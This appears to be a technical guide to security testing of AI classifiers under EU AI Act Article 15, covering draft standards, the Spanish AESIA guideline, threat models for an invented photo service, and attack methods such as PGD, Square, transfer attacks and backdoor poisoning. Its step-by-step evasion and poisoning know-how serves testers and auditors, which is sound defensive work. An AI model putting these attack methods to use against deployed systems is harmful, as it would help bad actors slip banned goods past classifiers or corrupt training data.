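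A related standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is further ahead. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286, making it the first harmonised standard of its kind for high-risk AI. It covers how a provider organises its compliance work, so the provider must still show separately that its system resists attacks. The formal vote had closed in June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, about four months before the citation. If prEN 18282 appears on schedule and takes a similar time from vote to citation, providers of Annex III systems will have several months to apply it before December 2027.

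The first edition may contain known weaknesses. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. They may not skip the vote for this standard, since its project page still lists one among the later stages (CEN, *prEN 18282*, 2026). In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, criticised how AI standards are developed and asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

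### What the draft would have providers test

DIN sells the draft from €149.80. The introduction, scope and most definitions are free to read, but only the headings of clause 11, on testing, are public. The headings show which kinds of test the clause covers, but not how demanding the tests are or which are mandatory.

The table matches the attacks in Article 15(5) with the draft's definitions and with these headings. "Probably" marks a match inferred from the headings.

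| Named in Article 15(5) | Meaning in prEN 18282 | Heading in clause 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating training data, or data that the system uses or retrieves in operation | 11.4, poisoning resistance testing |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating parameters, architecture, training processes or pre-trained components | Probably 11.4 |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs with a small change that causes unwanted behaviour; more broadly, attacks that alter correct behaviour on particular inputs | 11.5, adversarial testing |
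| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting, inferring or reconstructing training data, model parameters or hidden instructions | 11.6, confidentiality testing |
| Model flaws | Exploited weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation | Probably 11.7, model or algorithm exploitation testing |

Clause 11.2, on "life cycle triggers", presumably lists the events after which a provider has to test. A firm list would improve on EN 304 223, which only recommends a new test after a major update. Providers that retrain weekly will want to know whether every retraining counts as a trigger.

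The draft's dedicated heading for poisoning resistance is also new, since EN 304 223 does not explicitly require testing with poisoned data. The draft defines data poisoning broadly enough to include planting a false document in the files that a company's chatbot searches, even if the training data is untouched. Testers who use the narrower, more common definition could overlook those files.

Adversarial testing has the most detailed set of headings. They start with general requirements, then cover identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and stating assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These assumptions should show whether a test was white-box or black-box. The last heading does not show whether testers must also assume that the attacker knows the defences. Without that assumption, a defence could pass even if an adaptive attack would defeat it.

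The definition of an adversarial example could also mislead testers, because it covers only small changes. The attackers who fooled a phishing detector by cropping and blurring images made large changes. The term "model evasion" covers large changes too, so a test plan should use it.

Confidentiality testing covers membership inference, model inversion and model extraction if it follows the draft's definition. "Composite and red-team testing" (11.8) probably includes chains of attacks, such as model extraction followed by evasion. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a clause on threats to generative AI (10.6), but neither prompt injection nor generative AI appears in the headings of clause 11. Tests for these threats may come under adversarial or red-team testing.

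The last heading, "acceptance criteria" (11.9), matters most to anyone deciding whether a system passes. In the scope, CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. But the contents list, also published by DIN, gives the whole testing clause about four pages, and 11.9 shares its page with the start of the next clause. That is too little space to set pass marks for every kind of high-risk system, so providers probably have to set and justify their own limits.

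CEN and CENELEC also recognize that some techniques are not yet mature. A provider that cannot reasonably use one may choose another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. An assessor should therefore read these justifications as closely as the test results.

### The dispute over vague wording

In machine-learning research, "robustness" covers resistance to both accidents and attacks. The Act uses the word only for resistance to accidents and puts attacks under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues call this split artificial.

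When a camera system misreads blurred images, the Act's requirement depends on what caused the blur. Article 15(4) requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to rain on the lens, while Article 15(5) requires it only to be "resilient" to an attacker, even though the model's mistake may be identical and one test could find it. Nolte and colleagues suggest the difference is justified because providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over what attackers do. That makes sense as a rule about blame, but it doesn't justify putting less effort into simulating attacks during testing.

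The split is also inconsistent with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of a cyberthreat includes accidents. A certificate under that law can count as proof that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so the same procedure relies on two laws that mean different things by "cybersecurity".

The AI Act does not define an "appropriate" level either. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable, but "acceptable" also needs defining.

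The choice of metric can make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose a system checks 1,000 applications for public aid, 50 of them fraudulent. Normally it catches 45 of the frauds and clears all 950 honest applicants, so its accuracy is 99.5%. Under attack it catches only 5 frauds but still clears every honest applicant, so its accuracy is 95.5%. A provider can report this as a loss of four percentage points, although the share of frauds it catches has fallen from 90% to 10%. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to tell providers how to choose a suitable measure.

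They also object to the term "model flaws", which has no established meaning in the research, and propose limiting it to flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. They suggest testing whether a vulnerability is AI-specific by imagining the model replaced by rules that people wrote. A pattern on a T-shirt that fools a face-recognition model would probably stop working, so that vulnerability is AI-specific, whereas a stolen administrator password would still work, so that weakness is not. The draft standard now defines model flaws, but broadly enough to include ordinary programming errors.

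There are good reasons to keep precise limits out of the law. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can anticipate every attack and that attackers adapt to defences, so a provider cannot guarantee complete protection even against a known attack. A law that demanded such a guarantee would rule out most complex models. A single numerical limit would not work because the Act covers very different systems. For example, a limit on how many pixels an attacker may change cannot be applied to a system that scores loan applications. Standards can also fall behind the technology.

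The Act's flexible wording is therefore defensible, but only if a more specific text supplies the missing detail. For now, each provider has to work out that detail alone. If the final standard also lets providers set the pass mark, they will have a common list of tests but no common level of security. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Article 15, which could help. It must also encourage the development of benchmarks, but Article 15(2) mentions accuracy and robustness here, not cybersecurity.

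### Spain's guideline for the meantime

AESIA wrote its non-binding guideline to help companies before harmonised standards arrive. The current version dates from 10 December 2025, and AESIA planned to update it after the Omnibus. In the English translation, "investment attacks" means inversion attacks.

The provider first lists its assets, such as datasets, models and tools, and everyone who works with them. It then identifies each asset's vulnerabilities and chooses controls. If the provider hosts the service, it is responsible for all the measures in the guideline. If the customer installs the system, the provider must supply instructions for protecting it.

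To counter poisoning, AESIA suggests measuring how each batch of data affects the model's accuracy and rejecting batches that lower it. It also recommends searching for outliers, but investigating them before deleting them, because extreme values may be genuine. To protect training data from inference attacks, it recommends differential privacy and limits on queries from any one source. To counter model extraction, it suggests rounding the model's outputs or adding noise to them.

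AESIA proposes testing for malicious inputs by having one team develop the model while a red team attacks it with white-box, grey-box and black-box methods. It names free tools, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox. In one worked example, a provider builds a system that decides on public aid, and its red team automates attacks and repeats them whenever the developers change the model. This is more specific than anything in Article 15 and would suit a service that retrains often. The provider trains on ten years of anonymised decisions but still treats membership inference as a relevant risk.

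The guideline is more useful as a checklist than as a test method, because some of its advice is weak. It recommends extra networks that detect adversarial inputs, although Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. It also recommends defensive distillation, an older training technique that they also defeated. Against backdoors, it suggests code scans and penetration tests based on evasion, inversion and extraction. But a backdoor in a model's parameters may leave no trace in the code, and none of those attacks searches for a hidden trigger.

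AESIA also calls for performance indicators with clearly defined thresholds but proposes no values. A provider that follows the guideline must still decide what attack success rate it can accept.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). These providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red teaming, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection. A recital lists threats such as model theft, unauthorised release and the circumvention of safety measures, which would include jailbreaks. Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" means less than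 the "appropriate" level in Article 15, but the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions use the same word in both places. They find no equivalent in Article 55 of Article 15's duty to withstand accidents. If such a model is part of a high-risk system, the requirements of both articles apply. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

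## Choosing which attacks and attackers to test

Few of these laws and criteria specify an attacker, so the tester has to choose one, and that choice can determine whether the service passes. A service might withstand a stranger who sends 100 queries but fail against someone who has a copy of the model.

DIN SPEC 92001-2, a free specification from December 2020, sets out the order of steps for assessing robustness. According to *Widerstandsfähige KI*, DIN's brochure on the specification, an organisation first settles the scope, context and criteria, then analyses the threat model, then the impact, and then tests robustness. Countermeasures come last, based on the test results. The specification has 53 technical requirements, sorted by priority. A DIN SPEC is quicker to produce than a full standard and can later become the basis for one.

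The contents list of DIN SPEC 92001-2 shows the same five steps separately for attacks and for accidental corruption of data, which fits the split in Article 15. The specification also adds likelihood to the impact step. Ranking attacks before testing makes it harder to drop those the model later fails. The specification is more useful for choosing tests than for running them, because it has about five pages on likelihood and impact but only two on evaluating robustness against attacks.

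### An invented example: the photo service

The photo service is an invented cloud service for online marketplaces. Marketplaces send it the photos that sellers upload, and it returns a label, such as "furniture", "toy" or "weapon", and a confidence score. The marketplaces block any listing labeled "weapon".

The provider retrains the model every week on 1,000,000 images. Users supply 20,000 of them, each labelled with the category that the seller chose. The other 980,000 come from a licensed collection. Training starts from a model that anyone can download. Anyone can also open a trial account and send photos directly.

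### Listing assets and entry points

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American non-profit MITRE, divides a system into four elements: environment, platform, model and data. For the photo service, the environment includes the cloud accounts and storage. The platform includes the code that receives and resizes photos. The model is the trained classifier, and the data is the million images with their labels.

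The tester then asks how an outsider could reach each element. Sellers can reach the data by uploading photos, and trial users can query the model. Whoever published the downloadable model could have tampered with it. A flaw in the resizing code could let an attacker take control of a server without having to fool the model with an altered photo.

Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) applies the same exercise to each stage of a system's life, from planning to decommissioning. The last stage is easy to forget, but if the provider keeps old models, someone who steals one may be able to extract images that the provider has since deleted.

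### Describing the attacker

A usable threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, as well as limits on time, skill and queries. Counting only queries can make a slower attack seem to require less effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing.

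The photo service needs at least three threat models:

| | Evasion | Data poisoning with a backdoor | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A seller of banned weapons | A group of such sellers | Someone investigating a seller |
| Goal | Get a weapon photo labelled "toy" (targeted) or anything but "weapon" (untargeted) | Make next week's model label any weapon photo with a certain sticker "toy" | Learn whether a given photo was in the training data |
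| Knowledge | The public starting model, but not the current parameters | The same, and that the provider trains on user photos | The same, and a copy of the photo |
| Access | Trial account: label and score | Uploads, with a free choice of category | Trial account: label and score |
| Budget | 1,000 queries in one week | 200 photos in one week | 1,000 queries in one week |

The 200 poisoned photos make up 1% of the user-supplied images and 0.02% of the training set. Even an attacker who controlled every user-supplied image would control only 2% of the training set.

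### Ranking attacks by likelihood and harm

Hub France IA offers a method for scoring attacks. The tester rates an attack's impact on availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability from 1 (low) to 3 (high), then averages the ratings and rounds the result. The tester also scores technical ease by averaging ratings for time, resources, expertise, knowledge of the system and access, where 3 means the attack is easy.

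For evasion of the photo service, a tester might rate expertise at 2, because the attacker needs public tools, and the other four at 3, for an average of 2.8, which rounds to 3. For impact, the tester might rate reliability at 2, because some labels are wrong, and the other three at 1. That averages 1.25, or "low", even though the result could be an illegal weapons sale. The formula measures damage to the system, and Hub France IA lists the wider consequences for the organisation separately. A tester should also include harm to other people in the assessment.

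Averaging can also mislead because Hub France IA lets testers mark a criterion "not applicable" and leave it out. Membership inference might score 3 for confidentiality and 1 for each of the other three criteria, which averages 1.5 and rounds to 2. If the tester marks those three "not applicable", the same attack scores 3. It is safer to rank attacks by their highest single impact and use the average to break ties. Hub France IA warns that its ratings are subjective and that organisations must adapt them. It adds that an attack that took a day to prepare three years ago may now take less time, so the ranking needs regular review.

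MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, ATLAS, provides some evidence of how likely an attack is. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describe three grades of maturity. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real incident. Users can now filter techniques by grade on the website (MITRE, 2026). A grade applies to the technique in general, so a tester still has to assess whether the technique would work on the service being tested.

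Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, multiply the probability of an attack by its cost to work out when a robust model is worth having, given that it is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, and training costs are ignored, the robust model is worthwhile only if the accuracy it loses is less than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the loss must be less than 0.95 percentage points.

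The answer depends heavily on how much damage an attack does. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the same model allows a loss of about 8.7 points. To rank attacks, a provider therefore needs to estimate both how often they happen and how much damage they do.

Raff and colleagues also rate how realistic attack types are for an average company. They call black-box evasion realistic, white-box evasion impractical, and poisoning unrealistic or impractical. The ratings are their own judgement, and the one for poisoning does not suit the photo service, which trains on strangers' uploads. The case studies they examined also exclude attacks that people carried out without algorithms, such as the corruption of Microsoft's Tay. Sellers who deliberately mislabel photos would be doing much the same thing as Tay's users.

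### The dispute over realistic attackers

Academic tests of image classifiers usually give the attacker white-box access, which includes the model's parameters, but allow only tiny changes to the pixels. The attacker can use the parameters to compute gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect the output. Critics say real attackers rarely have this access and have little reason to keep their changes tiny.

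In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined the phishing detector whose attackers cropped and blurred images. They started with about 9,000 samples that had left the detector uncertain in July 2022, more than the 4,600 in NIST's account of the study. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data.

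A review covered 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, of which 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Only three of those 88 gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none measured human effort.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% reported enough access for white-box evasion, while 34.6% reported enough for evasion that doesn't require access to the model. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that 8 of 11 published black-box attacks needed.

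The mismatch was also large for poisoning. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data. For the photo service, that would mean at least 100,000 images, five times as many as users supply. Of the practitioners, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data. But many used data from public sources, and 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, so an attacker might not need direct access.

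All six attack types that Grosse and colleagues studied were possible in some of these systems. The survey may understate the danger because it covers only the routes that practitioners know about and were willing to report.

Two newer papers make the same criticism. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) finds a "striking absence" of documented cases in which attackers used gradient-based examples to cause harm in production. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls such attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders cannot normally query them or see their gradients. The photo service is easier to attack in this respect because anyone with a trial account can query it.

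Incident collections have grown, but they cannot establish how often each type of attack occurs. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but contributors fill in its optional fields inconsistently. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) classifies six cases from the database as traditional attacks and two as adversarial attacks with white-box access, but eight cases are too few to estimate a rate.

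The largest comparison is Lambros and Wilson's (2026) *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which measured how well an expert ranking of language-model security risks agreed with 6,639 classified incidents. Agreement was weak, at about 0.20 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the margin of error included zero. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate what share of data- and model-poisoning incidents their method would find, so they ranked that risk by the expert vote alone. A tester who ranked attacks only by incident counts could easily rank poisoning too low.

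Incidents also go unreported for ordinary reasons. A seller whose altered photo gets through will not tell anyone, and the provider may log the result as another classification error. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

Worst-case tests can be justified without evidence of past incidents. If a model correctly labels every altered version of a photo that the threat model allows, no attacker limited to those versions can succeed with that photo, whatever their knowledge or method, even if nobody has seen such an attacker before.

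In practice, testers can try only some of the images in *S*(*x*), so failing to find a successful attack does not prove that none exists. The argument also does not cover images outside the set, such as cropped photos if *S*(*x*) contains only tiny pixel changes.

An attacker may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests that an attacker could run a similar search without them by trying random changes and keeping the best. Raff and colleagues are sceptical of the need for robust models, but they expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest route eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security. They see a special risk for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

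The critics are right that tests should use the changes attackers actually make, but the defenders of worst-case tests are also right that some testers should know how the system works. Giving a tester the parameters takes the provider little effort, whereas a badly chosen *S*(*x*) can make the test irrelevant. The photo service should therefore have two evasion tests with the same realistic changes, including crops, blur and stickers. In the first, the tester has a trial account and 1,000 queries, which gives an idea of what a seller could do today. In the second, the tester knows the parameters and the defences, which indicates how much protection would be left if both leaked. The second test should also include tiny pixel changes, because they are easy to try and allow comparison with published results.

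### Recording what the plan leaves out

No provider can test everything, and Article 15 requires measures against particular attacks only "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider those words crucial because access differs so much between systems. A provider that relies on that wording needs a written reason for each attack it leaves out.

For the photo service, one entry might read, "We did not test prompt injection because the model accepts only images and returns one of a fixed set of labels. We will reconsider if we add a language model." Another might read, "We did not simulate theft of the model by a hostile state. The white-box evasion test covers part of the harm. We will reconsider if a government becomes a customer." Each entry should include a date and the name of the person who accepted the residual risk.

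The absence of known incidents is a poor reason on its own for leaving an attack out of testing, because incident collections contain little information about some attacks. A better reason is that the attacker would need access the service does not give, since an assessor can check this.

### Common mistakes in test plans

Some testers attack only the model, which can make the service look easier to attack than it is. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how a spammer at Facebook has to get past several layers, and the first ones block attacks that need many queries. Testing only the model can also miss the service's weakest point, which may lie elsewhere. *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, a study of 32 AI security incidents, traces many of them to neglect of ordinary good practice in security and privacy. For the photo service, at least some test images should go through the real upload page,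 which resizes and compresses them, instead of straight into the model.

Keeping the model secret helps, but relying on that secrecy is another mistake. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks work less well on real cloud services than in research papers.

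But secrets leak. One face-recognition company exposed its code and training data through a misconfigured web service. The antivirus company Cylance sold its detector to home users, and people worked out from the product which strings of text made a malicious file look harmless. The photo service can keep even less secret, since its starting model is public. A provider can count secrecy as something that makes attacks harder, but the service should be able to pass without it.

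Query limits are also settings that someone can change, and Grosse and colleagues advise against basing a security assessment on such settings. If the photo service allows 1,000 queries per trial account, an attacker with ten accounts can send 10,000, and a sales manager may raise the limit for a large customer. The tester should record how the success rate rises with the number of queries, so that the provider can see how much more often attacks would succeed under a higher limit.

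Providers sometimes treat frequent retraining as a defence. Raff and colleagues note that an attack may stop working once the model has changed enough. But the weapons seller needs an attack to work for only a few days, and each weekly retraining gives the group planting a backdoor another chance to get poisoned photos into the model.

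## Testing classifiers with malicious inputs

In an evasion test, the tester looks for a change to the input that the threat model permits and that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The laws and criteria described so far leave the search method to the tester. ETSI's technical report *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) fills part of this gap by describing twenty methods from the research literature. It contains no requirements, so a provider cannot claim to conform to it, but it gives auditors and researchers common names for the attacks.

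### The attack as an optimisation problem

A digital photo is a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Call this list *x* and its correct label *y*. The attacker adds a change *δ* (delta), a list of the same length, and the model receives *x* + *δ*. For an untargeted attack, the tester tries to solve this problem:

maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

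*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits a label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. The loss is about 0.05 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 95%, and about 3 if that probability is 5%. ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, and *ε* (epsilon) is the largest size the threat model permits. It is unrelated to the *ε* in differential privacy. *S*(*x*) is the set of permitted versions of a photo *x*, and contains every valid image *x* + *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ no greater than *ε*.

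For a targeted attack, the tester picks a wrong label *t* and tries to make it fit:

minimise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *t*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

A high loss makes a wrong label likely but does not guarantee it, so the tester has to check the label at the end.

Norms are different ways to measure the size of a change to an input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers changed. Photos usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which testers rescale to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 levels, which people can hardly see.

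A value of *ε* means little without its norm. Photos in CIFAR-10, a common test set for this research, have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that researchers often use.

### Attacks that use gradients

The gradient shows, for every number in the image, how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Computing it directly requires white-box access, because the calculation works backwards through the model. The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step, moving every number by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss.

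Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

1. Start from the original image or a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every number by a small amount *α* (alpha) in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Undo any part of the change that exceeds *ε* or produces an invalid colour. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then check the label.

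In symbols, each round replaces *δ* with Π(*δ* + *α* · sign ∇*L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*)). Here ∇*L* is the gradient, "sign" keeps only the sign of each of its entries, and Π is the projection. For a targeted attack, the tester replaces *y* with *t* and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

With a limit of 8 levels and steps of 2, a colour value that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection brings it back to 108. If the gradient changes direction, the value can move back down. FGSM can't make this correction because it uses only the gradient at the original image.

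The strength of a PGD attack depends heavily on its settings. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses 20 steps, while *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses 100 steps of 2/255. A tester who starts from the original image and takes three steps of 1/255 can shift a colour by at most 3 of the 8 permitted levels, yet could still report the result as "PGD, *ε* = 8/255". ETSI warns that PGD needs careful tuning and describes an alternative, auto-PGD, which starts with large steps, automatically halves them when progress stalls and restarts from the best image so far.

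### Attacks without the parameters

The Square attack is a query-only attack, so it needs no gradients. The tester picks a random square of pixels, shifts its colours by the full *ε* and sends the image to the service. The tester keeps the change if the scores move towards a wrong label and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink as the search continues, until the service returns a wrong label and the search stops.

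The Square attack needs confidence scores. If the service returns only a label, the tester can use the Boundary attack, which starts from an image altered so heavily that the model already mislabels it. The tester then moves that image towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

Testers can also estimate the gradient from scores, but this takes many queries. In the ZOO attack, the tester raises one number slightly, then lowers it, and compares the scores. A photo of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a complete gradient would take 301,056 queries. ZOO avoids this by estimating the gradient only for randomly chosen numbers, but it is still poorly suited to an attacker limited to 1,000 queries, like the one who targets the invented photo service. ETSI's overview table rates ZOO above Square for query efficiency, but the text of the same report,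 which is the better guide, describes Square as highly query-efficient.

A transfer attack needs even less access. The tester runs PGD on a substitute model, either downloaded or trained on the service's outputs, and sends the resulting images to the real service. This takes one query per image, plus any queries used to train the substitute.

Success depends heavily on the choice of substitute. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets, an older network design, and found that images that fooled one design generally failed to fool the other. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a tester should try substitutes of several designs. For the photo service, the obvious first choice is the public model its training starts from.

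Because some attacks transfer between models, ETSI considers it justifiable to build a database of adversarial examples for testing. Such a database makes it easy to check that a new version of a model has not become worse. But attackers can tailor images to the model they are attacking, so testing with images that fooled other models will usually underestimate the danger. ETSI also warns against systems that recognise the test examples and treat them specially, which is easier if the examples never change.

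### AutoAttack and robust accuracy

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so testers have fewer chances to weaken it by accident. Two are versions of auto-PGD, one untargeted and one that targets several wrong labels in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. These three need white-box access. The fourth, Square, needs only scores, so it can still work when the gradients are useless. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds.

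Combining attacks can lower the measured robust accuracy considerably. Suppose a model labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. Attack A makes the model mislabel 300 of those 940 images, attack B makes it mislabel 350, and 250 images are in both groups. Together the attacks succeed on 300 + 350 − 250 = 400 images, which leaves 540. The robust accuracy is therefore 54%, compared with 64% when only attack A is used and 59% when only attack B is used.

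The tester can calculate this only with a record of which images each attack caused the classifier to misclassify. If a provider's report gives only the two totals, an assessor should ask for the results for each image.

The assessor should also check which images the percentage is based on. Robust accuracy is calculated over all 1,000 images, including the 60 that the model got wrong before the attack. Jung and Szyller calculate the attack success rate only over the images that the model got right before the attack, which here gives 400 out of 940, or 42.6%. A provider that subtracted this from 100% would get 57.4% and might mistake it for the robust accuracy.

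A single good attack can be nearly as effective as an ensemble of attacks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), two individual attacks came within 2.8 percentage points of the full AutoAttack ensemble on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A defence that hinders one kind of attack can make the gap much larger.

Robust accuracy is also an average, so it does not show how easily an attack succeeds on the most vulnerable images. To look for such weaknesses, Jung and Szyller gave 1% of a model's training images a wrong label, trained the model with a standard defence, and tested whether changing these images by at most 8/255 would make the model return the original label. This worked for 91.10% of the images whose wrong label the model had learned. An ordinary attack with the same limit succeeded on 36.82% of the images it was tried on.

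The two figures measure different things. A photo of a cat labelled "dog" still looks like a cat, so the attack only has to reverse a wrong label that the model learned in training. The method also requires retraining, which an outside tester of a hosted service usually cannot do. It is better suited to a provider looking for weak spots than to an auditor who needs a comparable score.

### Older techniques and neuron coverage

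Several techniques in TR 104 066 are too weak or too slow to serve as the main evidence today. FGSM takes one step where PGD takes many, and ETSI rates the quality of FGSM's adversarial examples "low", so a provider that used only FGSM has barely tested its model. NewtonFool has the same rating. L-BFGS, from 2013, is slow and produces examples of only medium quality. For attacks that change only a few pixels, ETSI lists a 2016 method called JSMA, but researchers are still developing stronger ones, such as the attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026).

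The older methods are still useful for checking the test itself. PGD with sensible settings should fool the classifier on at least as many images as FGSM does, so running FGSM is a quick check that the test code works. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change but sets no upper limit on its size. ETSI says the attack therefore always finds an adversarial example, so a failure to find one points to a fault in the test.

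ETSI describes auto-PGD, FAB and Square separately but not how AutoAttack combines them. The report also covers only the machine-learning component, not how it works with the rest of the system, so testers have to plan the trials through the real upload page themselves. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) covers the wider test process, from planning to reporting, but has less than a page on adversarial attacks.

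TR 104 066 also describes neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold during testing. Neurons are the network's small computing units, each of which produces a number. The idea of neuron coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where testers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run.

As written, ETSI's coverage formula counts a neuron only if its output exceeds the threshold for every test image, so adding images could never raise the coverage. The measure makes sense only if a neuron counts when its output exceeds the threshold for at least one image.

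A finer version divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. For example, a range from 0 to 10 could be divided into five sections of width 2. Test outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 would reach two of the five, or 40%. Another version counts the neurons whose test outputs fall outside their training range.

These measures show how varied the model's internal behaviour was during the test. Low coverage can reveal that the test images were too similar, for example all showing furniture in good light. High coverage doesn't show how many images an attacker can get the model to misclassify, and a tester might achieve it with ordinary photos alone. ETSI cites a 2019 study that found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and advises against relying on coverage alone.

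For deciding when to stop testing, ETSI prefers direct measures of robustness together with a goal set in advance. One such measure is the largest distance around an image within which the label never changes. The CLEVER score estimates this distance statistically. The estimate can be too high, so a provider should not present it as a guarantee.

### How evaluations mislead

A defence can stop an attack without making the model more robust. For example, if a service rounds colours to a few levels before classifying a photo, a tiny change to a colour usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. The images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were absent and checking each image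 against the real system.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the team got around all seven. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many models that had seemed reliable scored far lower after Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack.

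Adaptive attacks became the expected way to test defences that hide gradients, but researchers often ran them badly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences that had appeared since 2018, all of which their inventors had already tried to test with adaptive attacks. An assessor therefore needs to know how the tester adapted the attack to the defence. For example, if a detector screens images before the classifier, the tester should add the detector's score to the loss so that the search favours images that get past both.

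Gradients can also disappear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that were so confident that the computer stored their probabilities as exactly 1 and 0. The usual loss then had a gradient of zero, which made the models look more robust than they were. The researchers overcame this with a different loss. An assessor therefore cannot rule out the problem just because the provider installed no defence.

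Not every defence has failed in more recent tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. One failed under adaptive attacks because its apparent strength came from gradient masking, while two that produced more realistic images lost only a little accuracy. At the larger limit of 16/255, however, an attack that used gradients from a stand-in network sometimes worked better than one using the true gradients. This suggests some gradient masking in these two defences as well, so their favourable result is less certain at that limit.

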